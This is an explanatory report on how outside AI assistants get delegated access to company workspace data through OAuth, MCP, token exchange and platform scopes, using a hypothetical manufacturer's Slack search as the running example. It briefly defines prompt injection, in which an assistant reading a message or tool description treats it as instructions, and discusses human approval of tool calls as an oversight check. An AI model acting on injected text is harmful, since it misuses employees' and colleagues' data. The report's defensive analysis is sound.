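# Delegated authorization when outside AI assistants read a company's workspace data

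## How an outside assistant gets access to a company's workspace

Companies keep many of their messages, files and records on workspace platforms. The large ones are Slack, Microsoft 365, Google Workspace and Atlassian. AI assistants from other companies can now search these platforms, read what they find and take actions such as posting a message. They get access through delegated authorization, in which someone with access to the data lets a program use part of that access, within stated limits, without giving it a password.

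Access depends mainly on two standards. OAuth, whose current version dates from 2012, covers how the assistant gets permission. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, covers how an AI application finds and uses what another service offers. OAuth was designed for ordinary applications, whose programmers decide in advance what the application will request. The example in its specification is a photo-printing service.

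### The parties

The organization is the company whose data is stored on the workspace platform, which enforces the permissions on that data. The employee has an account on the platform and wants an assistant's help. The administrator runs the workspace for the organization and can decide which outside applications may connect to it. The assistant's maker, such as Anthropic or Perplexity, runs the AI application, usually on its own servers. The assistant is called "outside" because its maker is neither the organization nor the platform.

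Connecting the assistant requires nothing from the people who wrote the messages it reads, such as colleagues, customers and a supplier's staff.

The same mechanism also works in the other direction, as when Slack lets customers set up its own assistant, Slackbot, to fetch information from other companies' apps. Outside assistants pose a harder problem for the organization because its data ends up with a company that did not hold it before.

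### OAuth: permission without a password

Before OAuth, an application that needed someone's data on another service asked for that person's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes several problems with this practice. The application had to store the password, typically in readable form. It could reach everything the password protected, and the user could not limit which data it read or for how long. The user could cut off one application only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. A break-in at any one application exposed the password and all the data it protected.

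OAuth gives the application its own credential. In the photo example, the user signs in with the photo site, which issues the printing service a token that works only for the purpose the user approved. Hardt's standard has four roles. The resource server holds the data, and the resource owner can grant access to it. The client is the application that asks for access. The authorization server checks who is asking, collects consent and issues tokens. When an assistant connects to a workspace, the assistant is the client and the platform generally runs both servers. It is less clear who the resource owner is, because the definition "an entity capable of granting access" fits both the employee who clicks the button and the company that owns the workspace.

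The usual sequence goes like this:

1. **Request.** The assistant sends the employee's browser to the platform's authorization server, with a note of which client is asking and which scopes it wants. A scope is a named permission, such as reading public channels.
2. **Sign-in.** The employee signs in on the platform's side, often through the company's identity provider (the service through which staff sign in to all their applications). The assistant never sees the password.
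3. **Consent screen.** The platform shows what the client wants, and the employee accepts or refuses.
4. **Code.** The platform sends the browser back to the assistant with a temporary code. The code does not open any data.
5. **Access token.** The assistant presents the code directly to the authorization server and receives an access token, a string that stands for particular scopes and a particular lifetime. It attaches this string to every later request for data.
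6. **Refresh token.** A second, longer-lived string often comes with the first. When the access token expires, the assistant trades the refresh token for a new one, and the employee sees no new screen.

Exchanging a code for the access token keeps the token off the employee's machine, where other software might pick it up. The browser carries only the code, and the token travels directly from server to server.

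Steps 5 and 6 also explain why access outlasts the moment of consent. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) gives a sample response in which the access token lasts 3,600 seconds (one hour) and the refresh token has no stated expiry. An assistant may therefore still have access in November because an employee clicked "allow" once in March. The grant, which is the record that this user allowed this client these scopes, stays in place until it lapses or someone removes it.

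Jones and Hardt describe the bearer token, the common kind of access token. Anyone who holds one can use it as any other holder can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* compares it to a car key, which starts the car for anyone. A platform that receives a valid bearer token cannot tell from the token itself whether the assistant or a thief sent it. The token is therefore still worth stealing, but OAuth is a real improvement because the application holds a more limited, replaceable secret instead of the user's password.

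### The Model Context Protocol

OAuth determines whether a client may access a workspace, but it does not define what an AI application can do with that access. Each platform also has its own programming interface and conventions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) supplies a common interface, so a developer can build one connection that works in many AI applications. The maintainers compare MCP to a USB-C port on its website.

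In the Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Architecture overview*, the host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The host creates one MCP client, a small internal component, for each service it connects to. The MCP server is the program at the other end, which offers data and tools. In OAuth, "client" has a broader meaning and refers to the whole application that asks for access. Below, "client" means the outside assistant as a whole unless the narrower MCP sense is specified.

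A tool is a function that the AI application can call, such as searching messages, reading a thread or sending a message. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of the inputs it accepts. The MCP client requests the list of tools from each server, and the host merges the lists from all connected servers into a single registry that is available to the language model. To call a tool, the model outputs the tool's name and inputs. The server runs the tool and returns the result, often as plain text, which the model reads.

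MCP servers can be local or remote. A local server runs on the user's own machine, typically for one AI application, which starts it directly, so the two don't need to authenticate to each other. A remote server, such as Slack's, runs on the internet and serves many clients at once, so it has to establish who is calling and what they are permitted to do. The protocol's maintainers recommend OAuth for this. The assistant usually connects from a remote server too, even when the employee is using an app on a laptop. According to Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP*, Claude reaches remote servers from Anthropic's cloud, whichever Claude app the person has open. A company's Slack messages therefore usually go from Slack's data center to the assistant provider's without passing through the employee's laptop.

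Under the Model Context Protocol's design principles, the full conversation stays with the host, and a server receives only the context it needs. Slack and other connected services therefore don't see the rest of the employee's chat. This doesn't protect the company's Slack data from the assistant's maker, because whatever Slack returns goes into the conversation, and the maker runs the host.

### When a language model chooses the calls

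A conventional application, such as one that posts calendar reminders into Slack, makes the same few kinds of request every day because a programmer wrote them. An administrator who reviews it can form a fair idea of what it will do with its permissions.

The consent screen sets the limits of what an outside assistant may do, and the model chooses what to do within them each time. The Model Context Protocol's documentation describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and call them automatically, based on the user's prompt and its own understanding of the context. Nobody who approved the connection could have listed the model's choices beforehand.

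The maintainers also recommend that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, but the protocol does not mandate any particular way of asking. The check varies by product and setting. Claude shows approval requests for tools, with an "Allow always" option that Anthropic advises people to reserve for servers and tools they trust to run unsupervised. In Claude's Research mode, which works through many sources on its own, the model can call connected tools without further approval, and Anthropic tells users to switch off tools that can change data before using this mode.

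The model uses what one tool returns to choose its next call, which may go to a different company. In Anthropic's *New connectors in Claude for everyday life*, a product manager pulls a query from Amplitude, an analytics service, turns it into a presentation in Canva and drops the link into Asana, a task manager, all in one conversation. Text from a Slack channel can likewise become the input to another company's server, even if Slack and that server have no direct connection. Slack warns developers to think carefully before they use its MCP server alongside others.

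An assistant that reads workspace data is exposed to prompt injection, which is text that an AI system reads and wrongly treats as instructions. The text may be in a message, a file or a tool's description, and the person who writes it doesn't need the employee's password or the assistant's token.

### How common these connections are

Most of the adoption figures come from companies with a product to promote, and the figures measure different things. Slack made its MCP server generally available to customers on 17 February 2026, together with a search interface for AI applications. Slack (2026) reported that more than 50 partners, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Perplexity, were building on the server and the interface. It also reported that search queries and tool calls had risen 25-fold since a limited release in October 2025. Slack did not give the starting number, which may have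 been small because the release was limited. Its documentation lists Claude, Claude Code, Perplexity and the code editor Cursor as ready-made clients.

Growth is easier to see on the assistants' side. Claude's connector directory opened in July 2025 and had passed 200 entries by the time Anthropic added consumer apps in 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the directory had over 950 MCP servers at the end of July 2026, with millions of people using them every day. Some of those servers belong to grocery and hiking apps, so the total overstates how many are for workplace use.

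The same announcement puts monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits at more than 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. Model Context Protocol (2026), the maintainers' release post from that day, puts them at close to half a billion. Downloads mostly track developers' activity, since automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly. Honeycomb, a software monitoring company, says in the release post that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries its customers run in a month, which is probably better evidence of use.

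An independent count exists as well. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, searched the internet for remote MCP servers and confirmed 7,973 live ones. Their breakdown by type of authentication is uneven:

| How the server checks callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
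| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The top row is less alarming than it looks, because most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive behind them. But one server held a company's customer records. The company had put it on the internet by mistake, without the authentication step that OAuth would have supplied, so anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. The researchers reported the flaw to the company, and it now has an entry in the public CVE register of vulnerabilities.

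These numbers suggest that by late 2026, an employee at a company that uses Slack can expect several well-known assistants to offer a connection to its workspace, and can set one up in a few clicks. They don't show what share of companies have connected an outside assistant.

### One question in a 400-person firm

A hypothetical manufacturer has 400 staff, all on Slack. Its workspace has 300 public channels, which any full member can open and search without an invitation. One purchasing employee belongs to 40 of them, as well as to a private channel where a few people discuss a pending deal and a channel shared with a supplier, whose staff also read and post there.

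Slack accepts only clients with a fixed app identity, either from its Marketplace or from the customer's own developers, so an administrator can approve or block each one by name. Suppose an employee wants to connect an outside assistant that the administrator has approved. The employee clicks "Connect", signs in to Slack, looks at the consent screen for a few seconds and accepts. Slack then issues the assistant a token tied to that employee, that app and the scopes shown on the screen.

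Then comes the question: what delivery date did we settle on for the new pump housings?

The model receives the question along with a list of tools. It picks Slack's message search and writes its own query, perhaps "pump housings delivery". The assistant's servers send the request to Slack's MCP server with the token attached. Slack checks whether the token is valid, whom it belongs to and whether its scopes cover the search, and then searches what this employee can see. Anthropic says that Claude inherits each person's permissions from the connected service and cannot reach a channel that the person cannot.

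The access the assistant inherits from this employee includes the 260 public channels that the employee never joined and may not know about. It also includes the deal channel and the supplier channel if the token carries the scopes for them. Slack has separate search scopes for public channels, private channels and direct messages.

Suppose the search finds three messages. In the supplier channel, the supplier's account manager offers 14 March. In a public engineering channel, somebody complains that the drawings were late. In the deal channel, a director cites the supplier's missed dates as a reason to lower the firm's bid. The model makes a second call to read the first message's full thread, which shows that a colleague accepted the offer, and returns 14 March as the answer.

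The employee reads one line, but the model has read all three messages and the thread, including the director's irrelevant remark about the bid. All of that text is now part of a conversation on the assistant maker's servers. The account manager, the engineer and the director took no part in any of these steps.

The assistant needed only two calls to answer this small question. Slack's published limit for reading channels is 50 or more calls a minute, so at one call per channel an assistant could open all 300 public channels in about six minutes, which no employee would do by hand. A vaguer request, such as a summary of everything the firm knows about the supplier, might well lead it to open many of them.

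The grant remains in effect after the conversation ends. The employee can withdraw it in the assistant's settings or in Slack's, and an administrator can also withdraw it. Until one of them does, the assistant can query Slack again to answer later questions.

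## Delegation: whose authority the assistant uses

When the purchasing employee's assistant searched Slack, it used the employee's permissions. It could instead have had its own account and permissions. This choice determines what the assistant can read and whether anyone can tell afterwards that a program read it.

### As the user, for the user, or under its own account

*RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an OAuth standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines two ways a program can use a user's authority. Under impersonation, the program has all of the user's rights within set limits, and the service receiving its requests cannot distinguish it from the user. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the service can identify it as acting for the user. A program can also act on its own behalf, using an account an administrator set up for it.

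| Arrangement | Whose access limits apply | What the platform can log |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation: acts as the user | The user's, within the token's scopes | The user only |
| Delegation: acts for the user under its own name | The user's, within the token's scopes, plus any limits on the assistant | The user and the assistant |
| Own account: a bot or service account | The account's own | The account, but not the person who asked |

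An agent that operates a web browser, such as OpenAI's Operator, is the clearest case of impersonation. It clicks through the platform's pages in the employee's signed-in session and needs no separate token. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online sign-in), South (2025) considers such an agent's actions nearly impossible to distinguish from the user's.

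A Slack bot has its own account, posts under its own name, and usually reads the channels people have added it to. If someone at the manufacturer adds a bot to the deal channel, a colleague outside that channel can ask the bot about the bid, and the bot has the access it needs to answer. South recommends keeping an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who will see its output. That is difficult when a shared channel's members have different permissions, and South reports that no popular protocol supports an agent working for several people at once.

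Despite its name, Google Workspace's domain-wide delegation is closer to impersonation. An administrator authorizes a service account (an account for a program) to obtain tokens for any user in the organization, limited to a list of scopes. Each token is for one user, and that user's access limits apply to the request. The program can act as a different user in the next request, so it can reach everyone's data within those scopes, and no user sees a consent screen.

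An ordinary OAuth connection like the manufacturer's falls between impersonation and delegation. Slack ties the token to both the employee and the app, so it has the information to record both. But South finds that platforms often log an agent's call in the same way as the user's own action. If the manufacturer later wants to know who read the director's remark about the bid, such a log would list the purchasing employee, who never opened the message. Adding the app's name would show whether the assistant was involved, but not which conversation prompted the search.

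Most organizations still don't seem to give agents separate identities. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which 21.9% of organizations treated agents as independent identities. Another 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, which are fixed strings that don't identify a particular person. These figures cover agents in general, not just outside assistants.

### Token exchange and the "act" claim

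RFC 8693 lets a program trade a token it holds for one suited to another service. The program sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the person it is working for. It can add an actor token, which represents the party that will do the work. Only impersonation is possible without an actor token. If the program sends one, the standard lets the server choose whether to issue a token that names both parties.

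The new token is often a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed set of fields called claims. For the purchasing employee, it might contain the following:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.platform.example",
  "aud": "https://messages.platform.example",
  "sub": "buyer@pumps.example",
  "scope": "search.public",
  "act": { "sub": "https://assistant.example" }
}
```

The "iss" claim names the server that issued the token, and "aud" names the service that should accept it. The "sub" (subject) claim names the employee, and "act" names the assistant as the current actor. If the authorization server left out "act", the token could give the same access with no mention of the assistant.

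A related claim, "may_act", names in advance a party that may act for the subject. The authorization server can check this claim before an exchange and refuse a program it does not name.

### When the assistant passes work to another agent

Suppose the employee also wants to arrange transport for the pump housings, and the assistant hands that job to a freight company's agent. The agent has to read the supplier's message thread to find the delivery date. If both agents use the same authorization server, the freight agent can exchange the token it received from the assistant for a new one. The relevant part would look like this:

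```json
{
  "sub": "buyer@pumps.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://freight-agent.example",
    "act": { "sub": "https://assistant.example" }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" identifies the freight agent, which is making the request, and the inner one identifies the assistant that passed on the work. An auditor could follow the chain back to the employee. But Jones and colleagues allow the platform to base its access decision only on the top-level claims and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. A platform that follows the standard therefore can't refuse the request because it distrusts the assistant.

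If the freight agent skips the exchange and uses its own account, the platform logs a request from the freight company, and the employee may not appear in the record. Tracing the request to the employee would then require records from the freight company or the assistant's maker.

The record is also at risk at the boundary between companies. The freight company probably has its own authorization server, which has no reason to accept a token from the manufacturer's side. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, describe a way across for companies that have agreed to trust each other's servers:

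1. The assistant gives its token to the authorization server on the manufacturer's side and asks for access to the freight company's service.
2. That server issues a signed, short-lived authorization grant addressed to the freight company's authorization server.
3. The assistant presents the grant there.
4. The freight company's server checks the signature and issues an access token for its own service.

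ID-JAG, a form of this grant for enterprises, relies on the organization's identity provider to vouch for the employee.

In this design, either authorization server can add, remove or change claims. This is useful because the two companies may know the same person by different identifiers, and the manufacturer may not want to tell a freight company which of its employees is working on a deal. The freight company's server must refuse a request if it can't identify the subject, so the final token will include a subject. But that subject could be an identifier that means nothing outside the freight company, and the token may no longer identify the assistant. Schwenkschuster and colleagues don't define a format for the claims passed between the companies.

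RFC 8693 doesn't fill this gap. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the RFC permits nested actors but has no common rules for building, preserving or validating a chain over several exchanges. Each company has to invent its own conventions, which another company's software may not be able to interpret.

### Does OAuth suit agents?

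Otsuka and colleagues consider OAuth "structurally unable" to govern agents that create further agents without human oversight. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, likewise find it a poor fit for changing chains of delegation. Put together, the criticisms form this argument:

1. OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent.
2. OAuth assumes a single hop, from one client to one service.
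3. OAuth assumes a client whose behavior is fixed in advance.
4. Agents work while nobody is present, pass work to one another and choose their actions as they go.
5. Therefore, OAuth does not suit agents.

OAuth's consent screen needs a person present, but the person doesn't have to stay afterward. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) note in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that continued access in the user's absence was a key requirement for OAuth 2.0. The OAuth 2.0 standard (Hardt, 2012) also lets an application get a token with no user involved. The difficulty comes after consent, for example when an agent working overnight needs access that the employee never approved.

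An extension called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) deals with that case. The agent sends its request to the identity provider, which asks the employee for approval on a phone or another registered device. The agent can keep working on other things while it waits. Otsuka and colleagues object that people can't approve requests as fast as agents produce them. They are right about an agent that makes thousands of small decisions a day, but one that needs an extra permission once a week could use CIBA without much trouble.

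The premise of a single hop describes the original standard well and is the strongest part of the argument. Token exchange has since added more hops, but Otsuka and colleagues find no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain verify the chain back to the person who started it. Services also can't easily check that each hop narrowed the permissions, as it should, because they have no common vocabulary for scopes. If one company's scope is called "files.read" and another's "documents.view", software can't tell from the names which allows more.

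Much of the everyday use of outside assistants avoids this problem. When Claude searches Slack through Slack's own MCP server, there is one client and one service. South judges that OAuth works well for such simple cases, where an agent acts while the user is present and stays within one trust domain (an area under common identity rules). But if a different company runs the MCP server, that server must also get access to Slack on the employee's behalf, a second hop that can be easy to miss. South notes that MCP had not fully standardized this step and that developers often built their own solutions.

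Zhou and Zhang (2026) explain in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent's plan is often incomplete when the user grants the agent authority. Ibrahim and Li add that a token's contents don't change after it is issued, while an agent can come up with actions that nobody listed.

Both observations are correct, but OAuth never checked how a client behaves; a platform that uses it checks the token and its scopes. If the scopes exclude private channels, even an unpredictable program can't use the token to read them. South and colleagues would base an agent's permissions on such resource limits, since the limits hold even when someone has tricked the model. The model's choices within those limits are mainly a problem for the administrator who reviews the assistant and whoever decides how broad the scopes should be.

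The opposing view is that agents need existing standards to be used better. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) set out to apply or extend widely deployed standards without defining new protocols. They work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI, Okta and Ping Identity, some of which sell OAuth products. Still, the available extensions address much of the criticism. Token exchange can record extra hops, CIBA can reach an absent user, and Rich Authorization Requests can describe a permitted operation in more detail than a scope can.

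This reply is convincing when an employee's assistant searches Slack directly. It is weaker when delegation passes between companies, because the extensions still don't provide a common, verifiable record of everyone involved. They also can't establish whether the employee wanted a particular action that the permissions allow. Proposals for task-scoped permissions are meant to narrow that gap.

### Proposals for identifying agents

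South and colleagues describe a form of authenticated delegation that uses three tokens. A user token identifies the person, as in an ordinary sign-in. An agent token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations. The person then signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and specifies the permitted scope and the conditions under which the delegation token remains valid. A service can check all three before it grants access.

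Authenticated delegation's main addition to RFC 8693 is the employee's signature. With an "act" claim, a service must trust the authorization server's assertion that the assistant is acting for the employee. With authenticated delegation, the service can also check a statement that the employee signed. The employee therefore needs a signing key, or software that manages one, which an ordinary consent screen doesn't require. In their 2026 survey, Zhou and Zhang still describe authenticated delegation as a proposal.

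South's later paper for the OpenID Foundation makes recommendations rather than defining a protocol. It calls for tokens that name the user and the agent separately, so that platforms can log both. It also warns that vendors are building identity systems for agents that work poorly with one another. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and Okta's equivalent, for example, manage agents somewhat like staff, with processes for approving and auditing them. Companies can use these products now, but an identity from one vendor's system may be of little use in another's.

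*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes an extension to OpenID Connect, the sign-in standard built on OAuth. The extension would go further on delegation chains by requiring systems to validate every step and to ensure that nobody passes on more permission than they hold.

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes the Agent Identity Protocol, which replaces the usual token with one made of a growing chain of signed blocks. The person or system that starts the work signs the first block, which sets the permissions, a budget, an expiry time and the maximum number of handovers. Each agent that passes on the work adds a block naming the recipient and the purpose. The agent can narrow the permissions without contacting the authorization server, but a block that widens them fails verification. The last agent can add a record of the result. In the freight example, the platform could check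 the employee's original limits and both agents' signatures in one token.

Prakash wrote working versions in two programming languages and tested them. With several agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total response time. It also rejected all 600 attempted attacks. Speed is therefore unlikely to be an obstacle. But these are the designer's own tests, and they don't show that any workspace platform accepts AIP tokens. Prakash also overstates the contrast with OAuth by writing that token exchange keeps no record of the original chain. Nested "act" claims can keep one, although intermediaries don't have to preserve it and can't narrow the token themselves.

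### What the IETF is working on

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and a draft lapses after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. At a meeting of the OAuth working group on 1 June 2026, one participant described using Claude to sort through recent drafts on agents and delegation. The minutes record 32 such drafts in six months, seven of them on the mechanics of delegation (IETF, 2026).

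Schwenkschuster and colleagues' method for crossing between companies is much further along than most of these. DeCock (2026) reports in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* that the IETF's steering group has approved it. By 21 August it was in the queue for publication. The IETF summary mentions many implementations, including version 26.5 of Keycloak, an identity server. Developers can therefore use the method already, though it doesn't specify which names carry over from one company to the other.

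Prasad and colleagues propose rules for that missing part. Companies would choose between a chain that the authorization server vouches for and a stronger version in which each participant signs its own step. They would also choose whether the recipient sees the full chain, selected parts of it or only the current actor. The manufacturer could then hide the purchasing employee's assistant from the freight company and still keep evidence for an audit.

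Other drafts overlap with this one. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) would add a separate, verifiable "delegation_chain" claim. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) would represent actors consistently across different types of token. *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (McGuinness, 2026) would carry evidence of the chain between online services that share an identity provider. These are individual drafts, and a company that builds on one now risks choosing a format that others won't support.

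Kasselman and colleagues' guidance has more backing, because an IETF working group on identity for running software has adopted it. Parts of the approach are already in use at the payments company Block, which, according to Otsuka and colleagues, runs a production system that combines OAuth with short-lived cryptographic identities for its software. This is good evidence that a company can identify its own agents, but it doesn't show how an unrelated company should verify them.

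The OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge, an early draft that DeCock describes, deals with human approval. An assistant's own app often asks the user to confirm an action, but the platform can't verify the answer. Under the draft, the platform could refuse a request and return a signed description of the operation that needs approval. The assistant couldn't change the description without invalidating the signature. The authorization server would then find the right person to ask, who might be the user, another owner of the data or someone in compliance, and issue a token for that operation once the person approved. This would suit a payment, or perhaps a message to the supplier, better than the many searches an assistant may run to answer one question.

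## Scopes: what a permission covers and what it leaves open

The token that the assistant holds for the purchasing employee gives access to only some of the firm's data. Which data the assistant can read depends on the token's scopes and the employee's own access rights.

### What a scope is

A scope is a text string that names a kind of access. Hardt's OAuth standard defines little beyond the format, which the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2021) words as "a space-delimited list of case-sensitive strings". A request to Slack might contain this line:

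```
search:read.public search:read.private
```

Each platform defines its own scope strings and decides what access each one grants. Their order doesn't matter, and each string only adds access, so a client can't ask for "all public channels except finance" unless the platform has created a scope with that meaning.

The employee's access rights come from channel memberships, shared files and job roles, and they exist whether or not an assistant is connected. Microsoft explains that the client and the user each need their own authorization before a delegated request can succeed.

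### The overlap rule

A user-delegated token reaches only what both authorizations cover. Microsoft describes the calculation for SharePoint, its system for shared sites and files: the service works out the application's permissions and the user's permissions, then intersects them. In symbols:

reach = S ∩ U

Here S is everything the token's scopes cover and U is everything the employee can open.

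The employee at the manufacturer belongs to the private deal channel, so that channel is in U, but an assistant with only the public-channel scope can't search it. If the finance team has a private channel that the employee can't open, the assistant can't search it even with the private-channel scope, because the channel is outside U.

### Slack's search scopes

Slack's search method for AI apps used to need a single scope, `search:read`. In February 2026 Slack replaced it with narrower ones. Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* lists six:

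| Scope | Token types | What it adds for the purchasing employee |
|---|---|---|
| `search:read.public` | Bot, user | Messages in all 300 public channels |
| `search:read.private` | User | The deal channel and the employee's other private channels |
| `search:read.mpim` | User | The employee's group direct messages |
| `search:read.im` | User | The employee's one-to-one direct messages |
| `search:read.files` | Bot, user | Files in the kinds of channel the other scopes cover |
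| `search:read.users` | Bot, user | The staff directory |

A user token represents the employee, and a bot token represents the app's own account. An assistant used outside Slack needs a user token for every kind of search, so only apps that answer inside Slack can search with a bot token.

The public scope lets an assistant search every public channel in the workspace, including the 260 that the employee never joined, because the person searching has to belong to the workspace but not to the channel. Slack requires this scope for search, so an assistant can't ask for only the 40 channels the employee uses, or only the supplier channel.

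The private scope adds the deal channel, and the supplier channel too if the firm set it up as private. Slack's search returns results from channels shared with other companies, so those results can include the supplier's messages. The employee has to agree to this scope separately and can withdraw the agreement later. But the scope covers all of the employee's private channels, so an employee who lets the assistant search a private supplier channel also lets it search the deal channel.

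The two direct-message scopes add conversations that people probably expect only the other participants to read, such as a manager's comments on somebody's work. The file scope does nothing by itself. It finds files in public channels when combined with the public scope, and also in private channels when combined with the private scope. The assistant needs another scope, `files:read`, to download a file's contents. The directory scope returns names, job titles, email addresses and time zones. In Slack's example, an assistant uses it to find out which of two colleagues called Jason the user means.

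Reading and searching require separate scopes. To open the full thread about the pump housings, the assistant needed a history scope, and Slack has one for each of the four kinds of conversation. Slack's *channels:history scope* describes the public one as covering channels that the app "has been added to", which is narrower than search. That wording suits a bot, which people add to channels, but its meaning is less clear for a token that represents an employee. If Slack applies it literally, the assistant can search the 260 unfamiliar channels but can't read them from beginning to end.

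### Google Workspace: the whole drive or one file at a time

Suppose the manufacturer keeps its contracts in Google Drive. Google offers apps a choice between broad and narrow access:

| Scope | What the app can do | Google's class |
|---|---|---|
| `drive` | See, edit, create and delete all the user's Drive files | Restricted |
| `drive.readonly` | See and download all the user's Drive files | Restricted |
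| `drive.file` | See, edit, create and delete only the files the user uses with the app | Non-sensitive |

Google recommends the `drive.file` scope. Its *Requesting Minimum Scopes* tells developers not to request a broad Drive scope if their features only upload, download or delete specific files.

The `drive.file` scope works well for an app that edits one spreadsheet, but less well for an assistant. If an employee asks which supplier contracts expire this year, the assistant has to look through files that nobody has selected for it. Google's MCP server for Drive therefore requests `drive.readonly` as well as `drive.file`. The assistant can read every file the employee can open, but it can change only files the employee has used with it. This division is sensible, though it protects the contracts against damage much better than against disclosure.

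Google's list of "restricted" scopes also includes those for reading Gmail and Google Chat. Under Google's *Restricted scope verification*, a company that wants one of these scopes must show that its app is of a permitted type and explain why a narrower scope won't do. If the data passes through a server, the company also needs a security assessment from a Google-approved assessor at least every 12 months. These checks cover the app and the company behind it but don't narrow the token, which still gives access to the whole drive after the review.

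Some apps don't need the review, including those that only one organization's staff use. This exception may matter more for assistants than Google intended. To connect Claude to the Drive server, Google instructs customers to create an OAuth client in their own Google Cloud project and mark it "Internal" where possible. Such a client appears to qualify as an internal app, even though the files go to Anthropic's servers. The manufacturer would then have to do its own checks on the assistant's maker.

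### Microsoft Graph: with a user or without one

Microsoft Graph is the interface apps use to reach Microsoft 365 data. Many of its permissions come in two types, delegated and application, that can share a name. In Microsoft's example, the delegated permission `Files.Read.All` lets an app read the files that a user called Tom can already open. The application permission of the same name lets the app read any file in the organization, with nobody signed in.

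Under the overlap rule, an application permission has no U, so its reach is S. For the manufacturer, such a permission could cover the files of all 400 staff instead of one buyer's. Microsoft prefers delegated access where possible and lets only two senior kinds of administrator approve application permissions. An administrator still has to check the permission type, because the word "All" appears in names of both types.

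Microsoft also has a family of "Selected" scopes for narrower access. With most scopes, an app can start reading as soon as somebody consents. A Selected scope takes three steps:

1. An administrator consents to the scope. The app still can't open anything.
2. Somebody with sufficient control over a particular site, list, folder or file gives the app a role there, such as read or write.
3. The app obtains a token that contains the scope and uses it on that resource.

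These scopes work with delegated tokens too, and the user's own rights still apply. The manufacturer could give the assistant access to only its purchasing site, while the employee could still open other sites directly.

The selection can still be fairly coarse. As michev.info points out, `Sites.Selected` opens every item in the chosen site and in any sites beneath it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Use Scoped Graph Permissions to Access SharePoint Files* (2026) notes that permission for a folder opens all the files inside. An administrator could select files one by one, but each selection creates a separate set of permissions, and SharePoint limits how many it will hold. Somebody also has to make the selection before the employee asks a question, which is practical for an assistant that only answers questions about supplier contracts but much less so for one that people ask about anything.

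Slack's search scopes have no equivalent, since none of them is limited to a specific channel. Slack tells administrators to control access by choosing which workspaces to install an app in. With scopes alone, the manufacturer could keep a public channel from the assistant only by making the channel private or moving it to a workspace without the app.

### What the strings leave out

In *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell consider scopes good enough for coarse requests, such as reading someone's profile, but insufficient for a request like "read access to directory A and write access to file X".

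The question about the pump housings has the same problem. A permission limited to that question would let the assistant read recent messages in the supplier channel to find a delivery date, and show the result only to the employee. Slack's scopes can specify "search" and "private channels", but almost none of the other limits.

Broader scopes don't identify the specific item an assistant may read. Google's per-file scope and Microsoft's Selected scopes can limit access to particular items, if someone knows in advance which file or site the assistant will need.

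Scopes don't specify a purpose either. The same token would also work for a question about the director's bid. Slack forbids developers from collecting workspace data unrelated to a user's query, but it can't detect a violation by checking a scope.

Scopes also leave open how much the assistant can read. A scope that lets it read one message lets it read the whole archive. Rate limits slow the assistant down but don't cap the total.

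Scopes normally set no time limit, and the data they cover grows while the grant lasts. If an assistant received the private-channel scope in March and a colleague adds the employee to another private channel in June, the assistant can search that channel without a new consent screen. One rare scope with a time limit is *Files.ReadWrite.Selected*, listed in Merill's catalogue of Graph permissions, which gives an app access for several hours after the user picks a file. It works only for add-ons that open Office files, so an assistant can't use it for general searches.

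Finally, scopes don't control where the result goes. Slack handles this well when someone calls an app from inside Slack, because it matches the search to the people who will see the answer. In a public channel, the search returns only public results, even if the token has the private scope. In a private channel, it adds that channel's messages, and in a channel shared with another company, it searches only that channel. But the purchasing employee asks the question in the assistant's own app, so Slack has no channel to match the search to. After Slack returns the text, only Slack's terms of use govern what the assistant's maker does with it.

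Lodderstedt and colleagues' standard could fill some of these gaps. It lets a client send a structured description in place of a scope, and each platform can define its own fields. If a platform chose to support it, a request might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "https://messages.platform.example/search",
  "actions": ["read"],
  "datatypes": ["messages"],
  "identifier": "supplier-channel",
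  "sent_after": "2026-01-01",
  "max_messages": 20
}
```

The standard defines the first four fields, and the last two are examples of what a platform could add. An assistant can't add them on its own, because the authorization server must refuse any field it doesn't recognize. A platform could include a field for purpose, but it could only record the stated purpose and would have no way to know whether the assistant kept to it.

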